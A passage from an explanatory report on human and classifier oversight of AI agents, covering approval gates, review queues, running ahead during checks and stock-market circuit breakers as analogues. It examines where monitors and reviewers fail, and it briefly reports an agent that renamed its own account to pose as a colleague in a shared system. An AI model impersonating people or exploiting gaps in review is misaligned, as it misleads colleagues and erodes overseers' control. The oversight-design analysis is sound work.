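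| ChatGPT's connected apps | Any action, any change or a higher-risk action, depending on settings | The user | A card with the app and the proposed action | The action waits |
| Dots, purchases | Every purchase | The user, by Face ID | An approval screen | No purchase |
| Mistral's Work | Any change in an outside system | The user | What the agent intends to do | No change |
| AWS's recommendation | A high-risk or irreversible action | A person, after an automatic filter | The action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history | A second reviewer or a safe default |

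### What the designs weigh

All these designs account for stakes by category, whereas the theory uses amounts. A Face ID check for every purchase treats a sandwich and a laptop alike, although checking the sandwich purchase may not be worth the interruption. The categories are crude, but developers can write them down without knowing what each file or message is worth to each user. They also do not depend on an agent's own estimate of L, which could be badly wrong.

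Reversibility is an explicit factor in how auto mode treats project edits, how OpenAI defines risk and how AWS sets its tiers. The middle tier, which only notifies the operator, suits actions that can be undone. A notice does not lower p, but it raises u if the operator reads it in time. It cannot help once an email has gone to the wrong person.

Only in the designs that use a model as reviewer does the decision depend on how doubtful the particular action is. Mistral's rule and the purchase check hold an action even when it is obviously right, so with a capable agent nearly all of their prompts will be for acceptable actions, and people's attention fades under those conditions. The classifiers estimate doubt from what the user asked for rather than from the agent's stated confidence, which seems wise given how overconfident agents are.

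Software reviewers are used mainly to avoid delay, yet none of the triggers in the table depends on how urgent an action is. An urgent change that needs human review waits as long as any other. The advantage is that an agent cannot skip a check by saying it has a deadline. But when waiting does harm, as with the leaked password, the user has to anticipate the emergency and allow a suitable interim step beforehand.

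### How companies supervise agents in practice

By April 2026, OpenAI ran most of its internal Codex use in the desktop app under Auto-review, measured by the amount of text the models processed. Internally, OpenAI keeps the agent in the sandbox, allows network access to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Anthropic likewise uses auto mode as its internal default.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that also use auto mode. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer had already built a similar system, in which a small model approved about 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. The engineer now runs three or four sessions in parallel. One agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes for review. Across all Claude Code use, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions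 than under the old default. These accounts come from the seller and satisfied customers, so they are better evidence of how people use auto mode than of how safe it is.

At Gusto, a software company, the classifier has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026. Anthropic treats this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If a session sends 26 acceptable actions to the classifier, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives the session about a 10% chance of at least one block. The share of sessions with a block therefore doesn't show how many dangerous actions the classifier stopped.

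All three companies combine the classifier with other controls. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and Gusto runs requests to outside tools through its own filter. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has standardised the steps an agent follows from research to finished code. A manager there said letting everyone build their own process without monitoring would be very dangerous.

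### Errors that begin before the action

A reviewer who judges one action at a time may see an error only after the agent has long relied on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The typical error entered in the first fifth of the run, and its effect became visible only after another two thirds of the run had passed. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information.

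In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. A gate might have stopped the renaming, because the change affected a shared system and the task did not require it. But there would have been little reason to stop a polite question to a colleague, and a gate cannot block waiting.

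The study suggests that an independent reviewer that reads the neglected evidence could catch many such errors. That favours a reviewer like Codex's, which receives tool results. Anthropic's classifier would miss a contradiction that appears only in those results. But the study includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often the same evidence would cause a false alarm in a successful one. The runs also come from public test collections, not deployed products, and a language model annotated them. Anthropic withholds tool results because an attacker may have written them, and the study's findings do not refute that reason. A system could use both kinds of reviewer, where the one that reads everything could object to an action but only the other could approve it.

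### When a person should still approve

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic advises users to review the agent's actions themselves instead of using auto mode. It wrote in March that somebody who already checks every action carefully would arguably be worse off with the classifier. The comparison with 1,053 testers, in which the classifier caught far more than they did, is consistent with this because those testers were mostly not checking carefully.

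The arithmetic supports the advice to seek personal approval at high stakes only if the person actually reads the request. Suppose an infrastructure change has L = 10,000 and p = 0.01, abstaining costs A = 10, and each review costs 1. With both stages of the classifier at their March error rates, checking has an expected cost of 18.1, so the agent would do better to abstain. If a person also reviews whatever the classifier approves, catching 60% of the remaining errors and wrongly refusing 5.9% of acceptable changes, the expected cost falls to 9.5 and the change is just worth considering. If the person catches only 5% of the remaining errors, the expected cost is 18.8, which is worse than using the classifier alone.

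Users have another advantage over any classifier, because they know what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the question was whether the user had agreed to an action, which the user can answer immediately. A classifier also has little basis for judging whether a message sent in a user's name is what the user would have written, and a mistaken message may do little financial damage but can't be unsent. At Nuro, the engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding switches it off when the agent reviews colleagues' work, and reads each review before it goes out. The manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

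An engineer at Gusto switches to checking each action by hand when an agent works on production systems. He weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be, and says he remains responsible for the result. His sessions last about 20 minutes, so he may see few enough prompts to read each one. That would be much harder for someone supervising an agent all night.

Users can approve some actions themselves without having to approve all of them. In auto mode, they can write a rule that always requires their approval for a particular command, such as one that publishes code, while the classifier handles the rest. In Codex, even with Auto-review on, the user still decides whether to approve each app that an agent controls through the screen. Rules that users write help only if they are few and cover actions the users would still want to review when tired.

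## How can the waiting be shortened or put to use?

While the clerk checks an address, the shop's agent can print the label, work out the postage and draft the dispatch message. If the clerk doesn't confirm the address, the agent throws that work away. In this approach, called running ahead, an agent carries on with later steps in isolation while a check runs, then keeps or discards the work depending on the verdict.

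### Working while a check runs

Suppose the check takes ten minutes and the preparation six. If the agent waits for the verdict before it starts, a confirmed parcel is ready after 16 minutes. If it runs ahead, the parcel is ready after ten. With m as the probability of a favourable verdict:

expected time saved = m × the shorter of the two times

expected work wasted = (1 − m) × the shorter of the two times

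With p = 0.10 and r = 0.9, the check confirms 82% of addresses. On average, the agent therefore saves 4.9 minutes per parcel and wastes 1.1 minutes of preparation. This is worthwhile unless a minute of wasted preparation is more than 4.6 times as bad as a minute of delay (0.82 divided by 0.18).

Running ahead also makes more checks worthwhile. With a ten-minute wait, a check was worthwhile only when L was between 87 and 220. Preparing the parcel takes six minutes with or without a check, so doing it during the check cuts the added delay for a confirmed parcel from ten minutes to four. The average cost of delay falls from 5 to about 2.5. If we ignore wasted preparation, a check is now worthwhile when L is between 59 and 466.

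*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model splits a task into steps, each of which passes its result to the next. Other model calls check selected steps, and depending on the method, this can make a step take up to 28.9 times as long. The system starts later steps while a check is still running, but only as many as will fit into the time the check takes. Users can also cap the expected waste, which is the chance that the check revises the result multiplied by the cost of running and checking all the steps that would need repeating.

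On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, running ahead cut the mean time to finish all the steps by 62.9%, but some checks were still running when the steps finished. The time until the checked result was ready fell by 48.7%, which is the relevant figure for an agent that may not act without approval. That time fell by 30.6% on a set of mathematics tasks and by 21.9% on a set of instruction-following tasks.

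When a check revises a result, Sherlock may still keep the later work if the old and new versions are worded similarly enough. For code and mathematics, this test recognised equivalent answers no better than chance, so Sherlock always discards the later work in those cases. Similar wording would be a bad test for addresses too, because 12 High Street and 21 High Street are almost the same text.

Running ahead saves time but doesn't lower the check's miss rate. Discarding work helps only if the agent does something different the second time, so Sherlock passes on the check's corrected result. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs, returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56 of the others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

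### Guessing what a slow tool will return

An agent waiting for a check already has a result it can use to run ahead, but one waiting for a slow tool has to guess the result. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model guesses what a slow call will return, and the system uses that guess to start the next call. If the guess is right, the next call has already started by the time the slow one returns.

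The researchers tested this on chess games between two copies of GPT-5. While one player thought about its move, a quicker version of the model guessed three possible moves, and the other player began preparing a reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and games took 19.5% less time on average over five runs. The system also correctly predicted 22% to 38% of the calls an agent would need in simulated customer service, and up to 46% in questions that required several Wikipedia searches.

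The simplest version of the method can save at most half the time. After a correct guess, the system doesn't guess again until the next call, so at best it removes every second wait. If guesses took no time and were right 54.7% of the time, the saving would be about 35%.

Guessing a call correctly saves little time if the call is quick. In *AOSPEC*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined 1,921 recorded runs of coding agents and found that the 17% of calls lasting a second or more took up 97% of all tool time. Guessing all the other calls correctly would therefore save only 3% of that time. When the researchers replayed recorded runs, the method from *Speculative Actions* saved almost nothing in most settings. Their own system saved 11.8% to 32.5% of total time, depending on how fast the model generated text. It concentrates on slow calls and runs some of them early in a copy of the environment.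 It uses the result only if the agent later issues exactly the same command and the environment has not changed since the early run.

Ye and colleagues also treat a person's reply as a slow call that software can predict. An approval is much easier to predict than a chess move, because users of coding agents approve the great majority of permission prompts. A system that worked ahead on the assumption of approval would seldom waste work.

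### Why irreversible steps must still wait

An agent should not take an action it cannot undo before the check is finished, even if approval is likely, because a rejection would come too late. During the check, the shop's agent can print the label but must not give the parcel to the courier. Ye and colleagues therefore limit their method to steps that the system can reverse or that have no visible effect outside it.

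*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how software can enforce this limit. The system predicts a coding agent's next commands and runs them in private copies of the workspace. It releases the results in the original order, after confirming that the files each command read are still current. It doesn't run irreversible commands, restarts of a shared service or final submissions ahead of time, and it blocks network messages from inside a copy. With the system, agents worked 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three benchmarks. An audit of 4,010 decisions about whether to release a result found no wrongly accepted results.

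How much an agent can do while it waits for approval depends on where the irreversible steps fall. If it must email a customer in the second of ten steps and needs the reply for the remaining eight, it has almost nothing to do while it waits. If the email comes last, the agent can finish the other nine steps first.

### One reviewer and many agents

When many agents share a reviewer, most of the wait is usually time in the queue. Naito's capacity condition, that the number of requests times the minutes each one needs must fit into the reviewer's time, is only a minimum. A clerk who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour, but requests that arrive at random times will form a queue well before they reach that rate. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula to people who review AI output:

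average time in the queue = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + v) / 2 × s

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, s is the average time per review, and v measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The table uses s = 2 minutes and the common textbook assumption that review times are exponentially distributed, so v = 1. Its times include both the queue and the review itself.

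| Requests per hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to a verdict | Cost of delay at 0.5 a minute | Verdicts that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 5 | 5% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 10 | 22% |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 30 | 61% |

In the parcel example, no check is worth waiting more than 12.4 minutes for. The average wait passes that limit at about 25 requests an hour, when the clerk is still idle a sixth of the time. Adding more agents at that point would make the wait even longer, though a manager who saw the idle time might conclude that the clerk could take them on.

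The last column matters if the shop posts parcels immediately and the clerk checks them afterwards. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, calls referral to a person "structurally too slow" when the wait is longer than the time in which the action can be undone. If the courier accepts recalls for 30 minutes, at 27 requests an hour the clerk reaches more than a fifth of the parcels too late to recall them.

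Occasional long reviews lengthen the queue even if the average review time stays the same. If every review takes exactly two minutes, the average time to a verdict at 24 requests an hour is six minutes. If 19 reviews in 20 take one minute and the other takes 21, the average review still takes two minutes, but the average time to a verdict rises to 25. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance can lengthen queues in this way, because most drafts need only a quick look while a few contain errors and come back later for long repairs. The shop could send the long cases to somebody else. Adding a second clerk to the same queue would help even more. At 29 requests an hour, it would cut the average time to a verdict from 60 minutes to under three.

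Each agent sees only its own wait, although its request also delays everyone behind it. At 24 requests an hour, one more request adds about 50 minutes of waiting in total, but the agent that sent it waits only ten of those minutes. Suppose every parcel has L = 100, so a verdict saves 6.2 before subtracting the cost of delay. If agents considered only their own parcels, they would keep sending requests until there were about 25 an hour. But the shop does best at about 18 an hour, when review saves it 67 an hour, compared with 29 at a rate of 24. At 27, review costs more than it saves.

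Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. Bartolucci and Vivo show that this is rational in their model, since each minute spent on one draft delays all the others. The reviewer lets more drafts through unread and reads the risky ones less thoroughly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who tires and finds that the safest policy sends a person fewer actions than the maximum. Neither result comes from observing people, but both suggest that a short queue can be misleading, because reviewers can keep it short by skimming.

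*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring both the speed and the quality of review. An organisation would set a maximum load per reviewer, then track how long actions have been waiting, the number of approvals per hour and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When reviewers can't keep up, the organisation could add more reviewers or pause low-priority agents.

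### Search, ask or carry on

An agent can avoid questioning the reviewer by finding a missing fact itself. Wang, Liu and Wang model several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can either search or do other work, and it can keep doing either after sending the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to each search, question and answer, and to each period in which a task remains unfinished.

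Each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is in the records. Suppose there is a 60% chance that old orders show whether a customer wants to sign for deliveries, and each search has a 50% chance of finding the answer if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. If every earlier search has failed, the second has a 21% chance and the sixth only 2%. An agent with nothing else to do should search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask. This number should be higher when an interruption would be more disruptive to the person.

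An agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask right away than an idle one. Suppose one search settles whether the records contain the answer, the odds are even that they do, and the person is available half the time. Let a period's delay, a question and an answer each carry a penalty of 1, and a search 0.1. An idle agent should search first, because its average total penalty is 3.1, compared with 3.3 for asking first. If the agent also has one period of other work to do, it should ask first, because the average is then 3.55 for asking first and 3.6 for searching first. The busy agent can work while the person answers, but searching would take time away from that work.

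Asking first is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer before the person gets to it. If it couldn't withdraw the question, it should search first. When the agent asks first, the person answers 75% of the time instead of 50%, so a team that judged its agents by how few questions they asked would prefer searching first, even though it is worse overall.

### Which question should the person answer first?

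When several questions are waiting, no score based only on an agent's own task always ranks them in the right order for answering. Wang, Liu and Wang illustrate this with three tasks. Each period of delay causes a loss of 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. There is a 75% chance that the records contain the answer for A and a 10% chance for B, while only the person knows the answer for C.

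If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A first because it is more urgent. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first while A's agent searches, because that agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. With all three waiting, the total loss is 7.36 if the person answers B first and 7.65 if they answer A first. A and B are the same in both cases, so a rule that scores each task separately could not produce both orders.

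Calculating the best order exactly soon becomes impractical, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The researchers' "pairwise coordination policy" solves small problems exactly and adds up the results. For each pair of tasks, it finds the added cost of sharing a person, which is the lowest cost when the two share one minus the cost when each has its own. Suppose two agents can do nothing until they get an answer, delay costs 4 per period for one and 1 for the other, and the person is available half the time. The person answers the agent with the higher delay cost first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, and the added cost is 2.

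The policy estimates the total future cost by adding the cost of each task alone to the prices of all the pairs. In every period it chooses the searches, questions and answers that minimise the immediate cost plus this estimate. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that this is optimal when at most two tasks still lack an answer. If searching can no longer help anyone, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum. For the situations in between, they give a bound that has to be calculated for each case.

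In the 864 simulated cases, each with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. Compared with three simple rules, it saved 18% against agents that always ask and put the most urgent question first, 29% against agents that search once and then ask, and 31% against agents that ask in random order.

The prices contributed little in these small groups. A version of the policy that weighed searching against asking for each task, but ignored the delay to other tasks, cost only about 1% more on average. In simulations, including the prices saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. Somebody with three or four agents would therefore get most of the benefit if each agent chose well between searching and asking, without coordinating with the others.

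The researchers also had language models carry out procurement tasks in groups of four. The policy had the lowest or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings. It helped most when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, where it saved 11.2% compared with the version without prices. That figure is very uncertain because there were only ten groups per setting.

The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that agents always know when a search has succeeded. In the procurement tasks, the agents did recognise every successful search, but the person was simulated by a script that always gave the right answer. The model also doesn't let an agent proceed on its best guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, as running ahead does. The policy also needs an estimate of how often the person is available, and when this estimate was too low,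 the cost was as much as 10.3% above the optimum.

### Fewer, larger requests

The model lets the person answer only one question at a time, whereas people often deal with several in one sitting. Suppose the clerk needs three minutes to break off other work and return to it, plus two minutes per request. The clerk can then handle 12 requests an hour one by one, or 24 an hour in groups of six, since each group takes 15 minutes.

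Grouping makes early requests wait for later ones. If the clerk looks at requests once an hour, they wait half an hour on average before the clerk starts, which is too long for any parcel in the running example. Grouping suits requests with a low d, such as routine changes to the shop's website. It can also help a reviewer notice harm that no single request shows. For example, a reviewer who sees a request to delete a backup next to a request to overwrite the original may notice that together they would destroy the data. A button that approves the whole group at once would undo much of this benefit.

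Approving a whole plan shortens the waiting further, because one decision covers actions the agent has not yet proposed. If a task has ten actions and each waits ten minutes for approval, the total wait is 100 minutes. Approving the plan in 20 minutes instead would save 80 minutes. Users also seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents' behaviour, explains that checking the full plan beforehand can prevent irreversible effects, but only if the plan is complete before the agent starts. The survey adds that checking each action as it comes up works even when the agent plans as it goes, but can't take account of actions the agent has not yet generated.

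*Soteria* (2026) first tries to prove that an agent's plan satisfies a set of written rules. Then, while the agent works, a monitor compares every tool call with those rules and blocks any call that would break one. The monitor is necessary because the agent may depart from the plan and the proof may not cover every rule. If a tool behaves differently from its description, Soteria stops the run, since the proof relied on that description.

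### How much review does a target require?

A reviewer's load also depends on how well an agent can identify its own doubtful results. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measure how much human review an agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer. Answers above a threshold counted as final, and the rest went to a person:

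reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

The researchers chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the test showed with 95% confidence that reliability was at least 76%.

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The difference matters more once there is a queue. If each system produced 60 answers an hour and its reviewer could handle 30 an hour, the average time to a verdict would be about nine minutes for GPT-5.4 and five for Sonnet 5.

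To allow for chance, the researchers had set the thresholds to reach 81% on the first half of the cases, which left a margin of five points. If people had reviewed answers picked at random, either system would have needed review of nearly half its answers to reach that level. Using Sonnet 5's confidence to choose which answers to review therefore reduced the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points, and using GPT-5.4's reduced it by about eight. Even with the five-point margin, GLM-5.2 did not qualify. It sent only 10.9% of its answers for review and reached 76.2% in the test, but that result was also compatible with a true reliability of 72.5%.

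The comparison at a single target is rough because some systems use only a few different confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five, and no threshold between them met the requirement, so it qualified only by sending every answer to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without having anyone review the answers, that review succeeds 90% of the time. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. They also calculated the lowest review success rate at which each system would still qualify, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 therefore needs more accurate reviewers and more of their time, but a longer queue is likely to make them less careful.

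## What do trading halts show about automatic pauses?

When agents send requests faster than a clerk can read them, the shop could pause all its agents. A circuit breaker automatically stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988, and their records show to the second when each recent pause began and how prices moved afterwards.

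### The US rule and its history

Trading in all US shares and share options stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies' share prices, falls 7% below its previous close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt can start at or after 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the market closes, and each can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time. NYSE and Nasdaq, the two main US exchanges, still listed these thresholds in mid-2026. As of early 2026, the latest halts were in March 2020, according to the trading website ConvexTrade.

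The thresholds for halting trading have changed several times. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces them back to 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%. A rule introduced the next year stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, then about 12% and 19%. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but by that October a fall of 350 points was only 4.5%.

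On 27 October 1997, the Dow had fallen 350 points by 2:36 p.m., which triggered a half-hour trading halt. That fall had taken more than five hours, but after trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. This doesn't prove that the halt sped up the selling, because the fall may already have been accelerating. But SEC staff concluded that there had been little reason to halt trading. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945, and they found little evidence that the market was running short of buyers.

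After the 1997 halt, the exchanges raised the circuit-breaker thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%, which turned out to be too high. On 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly sold for a penny, but the fall didn't trigger a market-wide halt. If we treat a circuit breaker as a reviewer, the 1997 halt was a false alarm and the lack of one in 2010 was a miss. In 2012, the exchanges chose today's thresholds, which are roughly between the two earlier sets.

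### China in 2016 and the US in 2020

China adopted a similar rule after large price swings in 2015. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 Chinese shares, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended trading for the day (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*). The index reached both limits on the first trading day under the rule. Three days later it did so again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. China's regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020, *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a working paper from the EU's securities regulator).

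The four US halts of 2020 fell within ten days in March, as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | First halt | After trading resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 1997, US | 2:36 p.m., at −4.5% | Reached the next limit in 24 minutes; closed for the day |
| 4 January 2016, China | At −5% | Reached the next limit in 7 minutes; closed for the day |
| 7 January 2016, China | At −5% | Reached the next limit; closed 30 minutes after opening |
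| 9 March 2020, US | 9:34:13 a.m., at −7% | Fell as low as −8.0%; ended at −7.6% |
| 12 March 2020, US | 9:35:44 a.m., at −7% | Fell as low as −9.6%; ended at −9.5% |
| 16 March 2020, US | 9:30:01 a.m., at −7% | Fell as low as −12.2%; ended at −12% |
| 18 March 2020, US | 12:56:17 p.m., at −7% | Fell as low as −9.8%; ended at −5.2% |

Prices fell below the first threshold on all seven days, but the distance to the next threshold varied. China's index had to fall two more percentage points for the market to close for the day, while the S&P 500 had to fall six more for another 15-minute halt. If the US had copied China's spacing and closed the market after a 9% fall, the same prices would have ended trading early on three of the four days in March 2020.

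### Why a halt may bring itself closer

Traders who expect a halt may trade before it, which can make the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose a fund has to raise cash today. Selling immediately would cost it $2 million through lower prices, while a halt that lasted until tomorrow would cost it $10 million. The fund should sell immediately if it thinks the chance of such a halt is above 20%. But its sale pushes prices down, which raises the chance of a halt and gives the next fund a reason to sell. If the halt lasted only 15 minutes and cost the fund $1 million, the fund would have no reason to hurry even if the halt were certain.

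Chen, Petukhov and Wang model a circuit breaker in a market with two groups of investors, optimists and pessimists. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares. Once the market closes, they cannot sell, whatever news arrives, and might be unable to repay their loans, so they borrow less as the price approaches the threshold. At the threshold, the pessimists' view alone determines the price, even if they own only a small part of the market's wealth. When the price is far from the threshold, the circuit breaker hardly changes the chance of reaching it. This effect grows as the price gets closer, then disappears when the price is so close that it would almost certainly cross the threshold without a circuit breaker.

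In this model a halt lasts until the end of the day, so the model fits China's 7% limit or the US 20% limit better than a 15-minute pause. The model also assumes a flawless market, where a halt has nothing to correct. The published version, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), reaches the more balanced conclusion that a halt can benefit investors overall if much of the trading is irrational speculation, and harm them if they trade mainly to share risk. It also reports market data that support the model's predictions, including that volatility (the size of price swings) rises sharply as the price approaches the threshold.

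The magnet effect can make price records from before a circuit breaker existed an unreliable basis for choosing its threshold. Those records show how often prices fell by a given amount when nobody expected a halt. If traders now sell early to avoid being locked in, halts will occur more often than the records suggest, and a threshold based on them will be too tight.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

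The strongest evidence for the effect comes from China. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) analysed more than 30 million observations of trading around the four Chinese halts. Share prices tended to fall further as the market approached a limit, and this tendency was stronger for the limit that ended the day than for the one that triggered a 15-minute pause, as we would expect from the example of the fund. But all the observations come from two days in one market when investors were frightened, so the result is less general than the size of the sample makes it look.

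By contrast, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study by the World Federation of Exchanges, found that traders in US markets tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts of March 2020. It also found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. The federation represents exchanges, which run circuit breakers and have an interest in showing that the breakers work.

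A study by Brogaard and Roshak has a better comparison, as Guillaumie and colleagues explain. The SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares in stages, so they could compare shares that had them with shares that did not yet. They found no magnet effect. Well-informed traders held back some of their trading as a price approached its limit, because a halt would stop them from trading on what they knew. Extreme price moves became less frequent and less severe. Other studies found that prices or trading accelerated towards limits on individual shares in Taiwan, India and South Korea, although the evidence was strong only for rises in Taiwan and appeared only for falls in India. The magnet effect therefore seems to depend on the market and on what traders would lose in a halt.

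### What four halts can establish

The working group concluded that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members represented the exchanges and FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, and its advisers came from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four trading firms. The members and advisers knew how the halts worked in practice, but the exchanges were judging their own rule.

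The group's conclusion against a magnet effect is stronger than its evidence supports. It argues that because prices kept falling after each halt, the market must have settled at a level that had little to do with the 7% threshold. But the magnet effect concerns how prices reach a threshold, and a later fall is little evidence about that. Three of the halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their own limits overnight. (Futures are contracts whose price follows the index, and they trade while the stock market is closed.) The halt on 16 March came after one second, before most shares had traded. The index approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The evidence about the 13% threshold is better, because the index came within a percentage point of it on 16 March and then moved away. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold,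 which no fall has come near.

It is also hard to tell whether the halts calmed the market. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, but the first minutes of a trading day are often the most volatile, so prices might have settled anyway. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending two days later. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to isolate the effect of the halts by comparing changes between groups over time. It finds that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but people also traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest.

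Even if all four halts had helped, that record would be compatible with a success rate as low as 47%. That figure assumes the halts were independent, but they all came from a single crisis. Traders also learned from one halt to the next, which may be why shares reopened fastest on 18 March.

The halts show that exchanges can stop a very large market quickly. All of the stocks, more than 9,000 in total, stopped trading on time. The weak point was the futures exchange, CME, where staff stopped trading by hand after hearing about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which people traded about 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached them after the halts began.

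### What has to happen during a pause

Like any other hold, a pause is useful only if it provides information that could change the next decision. If the shop held a parcel for 15 minutes and nobody checked the address, the shop would lose 7.5 from the delay and gain nothing.

In a market, the missing information is the price at which other people are willing to trade. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish price falls that reflect real news about what shares are worth from falls that happen because sellers temporarily outnumber buyers. A halt can correct a temporary imbalance by giving potential buyers time to notice that shares have become cheap and to place orders. If the shares really are worth less, a halt only delays the fall.

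European exchanges typically use the pause to collect this information. Traders can place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange doesn't execute any. It then works out the price at which the most shares would trade. If that price is still outside the permitted range, the pause continues. The length of the pause therefore depends on the orders as well as on a timer.

Guillaumie and colleagues studied 8,896 halts in individual shares and funds on EU markets between April and December 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after the halts, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive. Some of the shares also traded on a smaller exchange that stayed open during the halt. Activity there dropped drastically because investors, though free to trade, waited for the main exchange to set a price.

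The US futures market changed its rules in October 2020 for a similar reason. Futures now resume trading ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so people who want to trade shares have five minutes to see what others think the whole market is worth before share trading resumes. CME also widened the overnight limit on futures from 5% to 7%. Under the old limit, when futures had stopped at −5%, traders could not tell from them whether shares were likely to open below −7%. No market-wide halt had occurred under the new rules by mid-2026.

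The shop could restart its agents in the same way. If it has stopped 20 of them because of a suspicious run of refunds, it could let one resume under close supervision and see whether the problem returns before restarting the rest. It should also let all of them keep reading order records during the pause, since blocking the search for the cause would make the pause longer.

### Checking each order before it reaches the market

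A market-wide halt begins only after prices have moved. Exchanges can also reject an individual order whose price or size exceeds a limit, while everyone else keeps trading. EU law requires exchanges to be able to do both. In the US, the SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches an exchange if it appears to be a mistake or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit.

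The SEC first enforced this rule against Knight Capital, a large US trading firm. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, and in 2013 it paid a $12 million penalty for inadequate controls.

Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so a reviewer who took ten minutes to respond would have allowed another $100 million in losses. The market-wide circuit breaker offered no protection because one firm's errors were far too small to move the index by 7%. Checking each trade separately might not have helped much either, since the average loss per trade was only about $115. A running total could have exposed the problem early. A capital limit uses such a total to block the next order when the firm's overall exposure is too high.

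An agent's small actions can add up similarly. If the shop lets its agent refund up to 20 without review, the agent can still give away 2,000 in a hundred refunds. A daily limit of 200 would stop it after ten refunds of 20. The limit doesn't depend on judging whether a particular refund is right, so it still helps when the reviewer keeps making the same mistake.

### Where the comparison with agents fails

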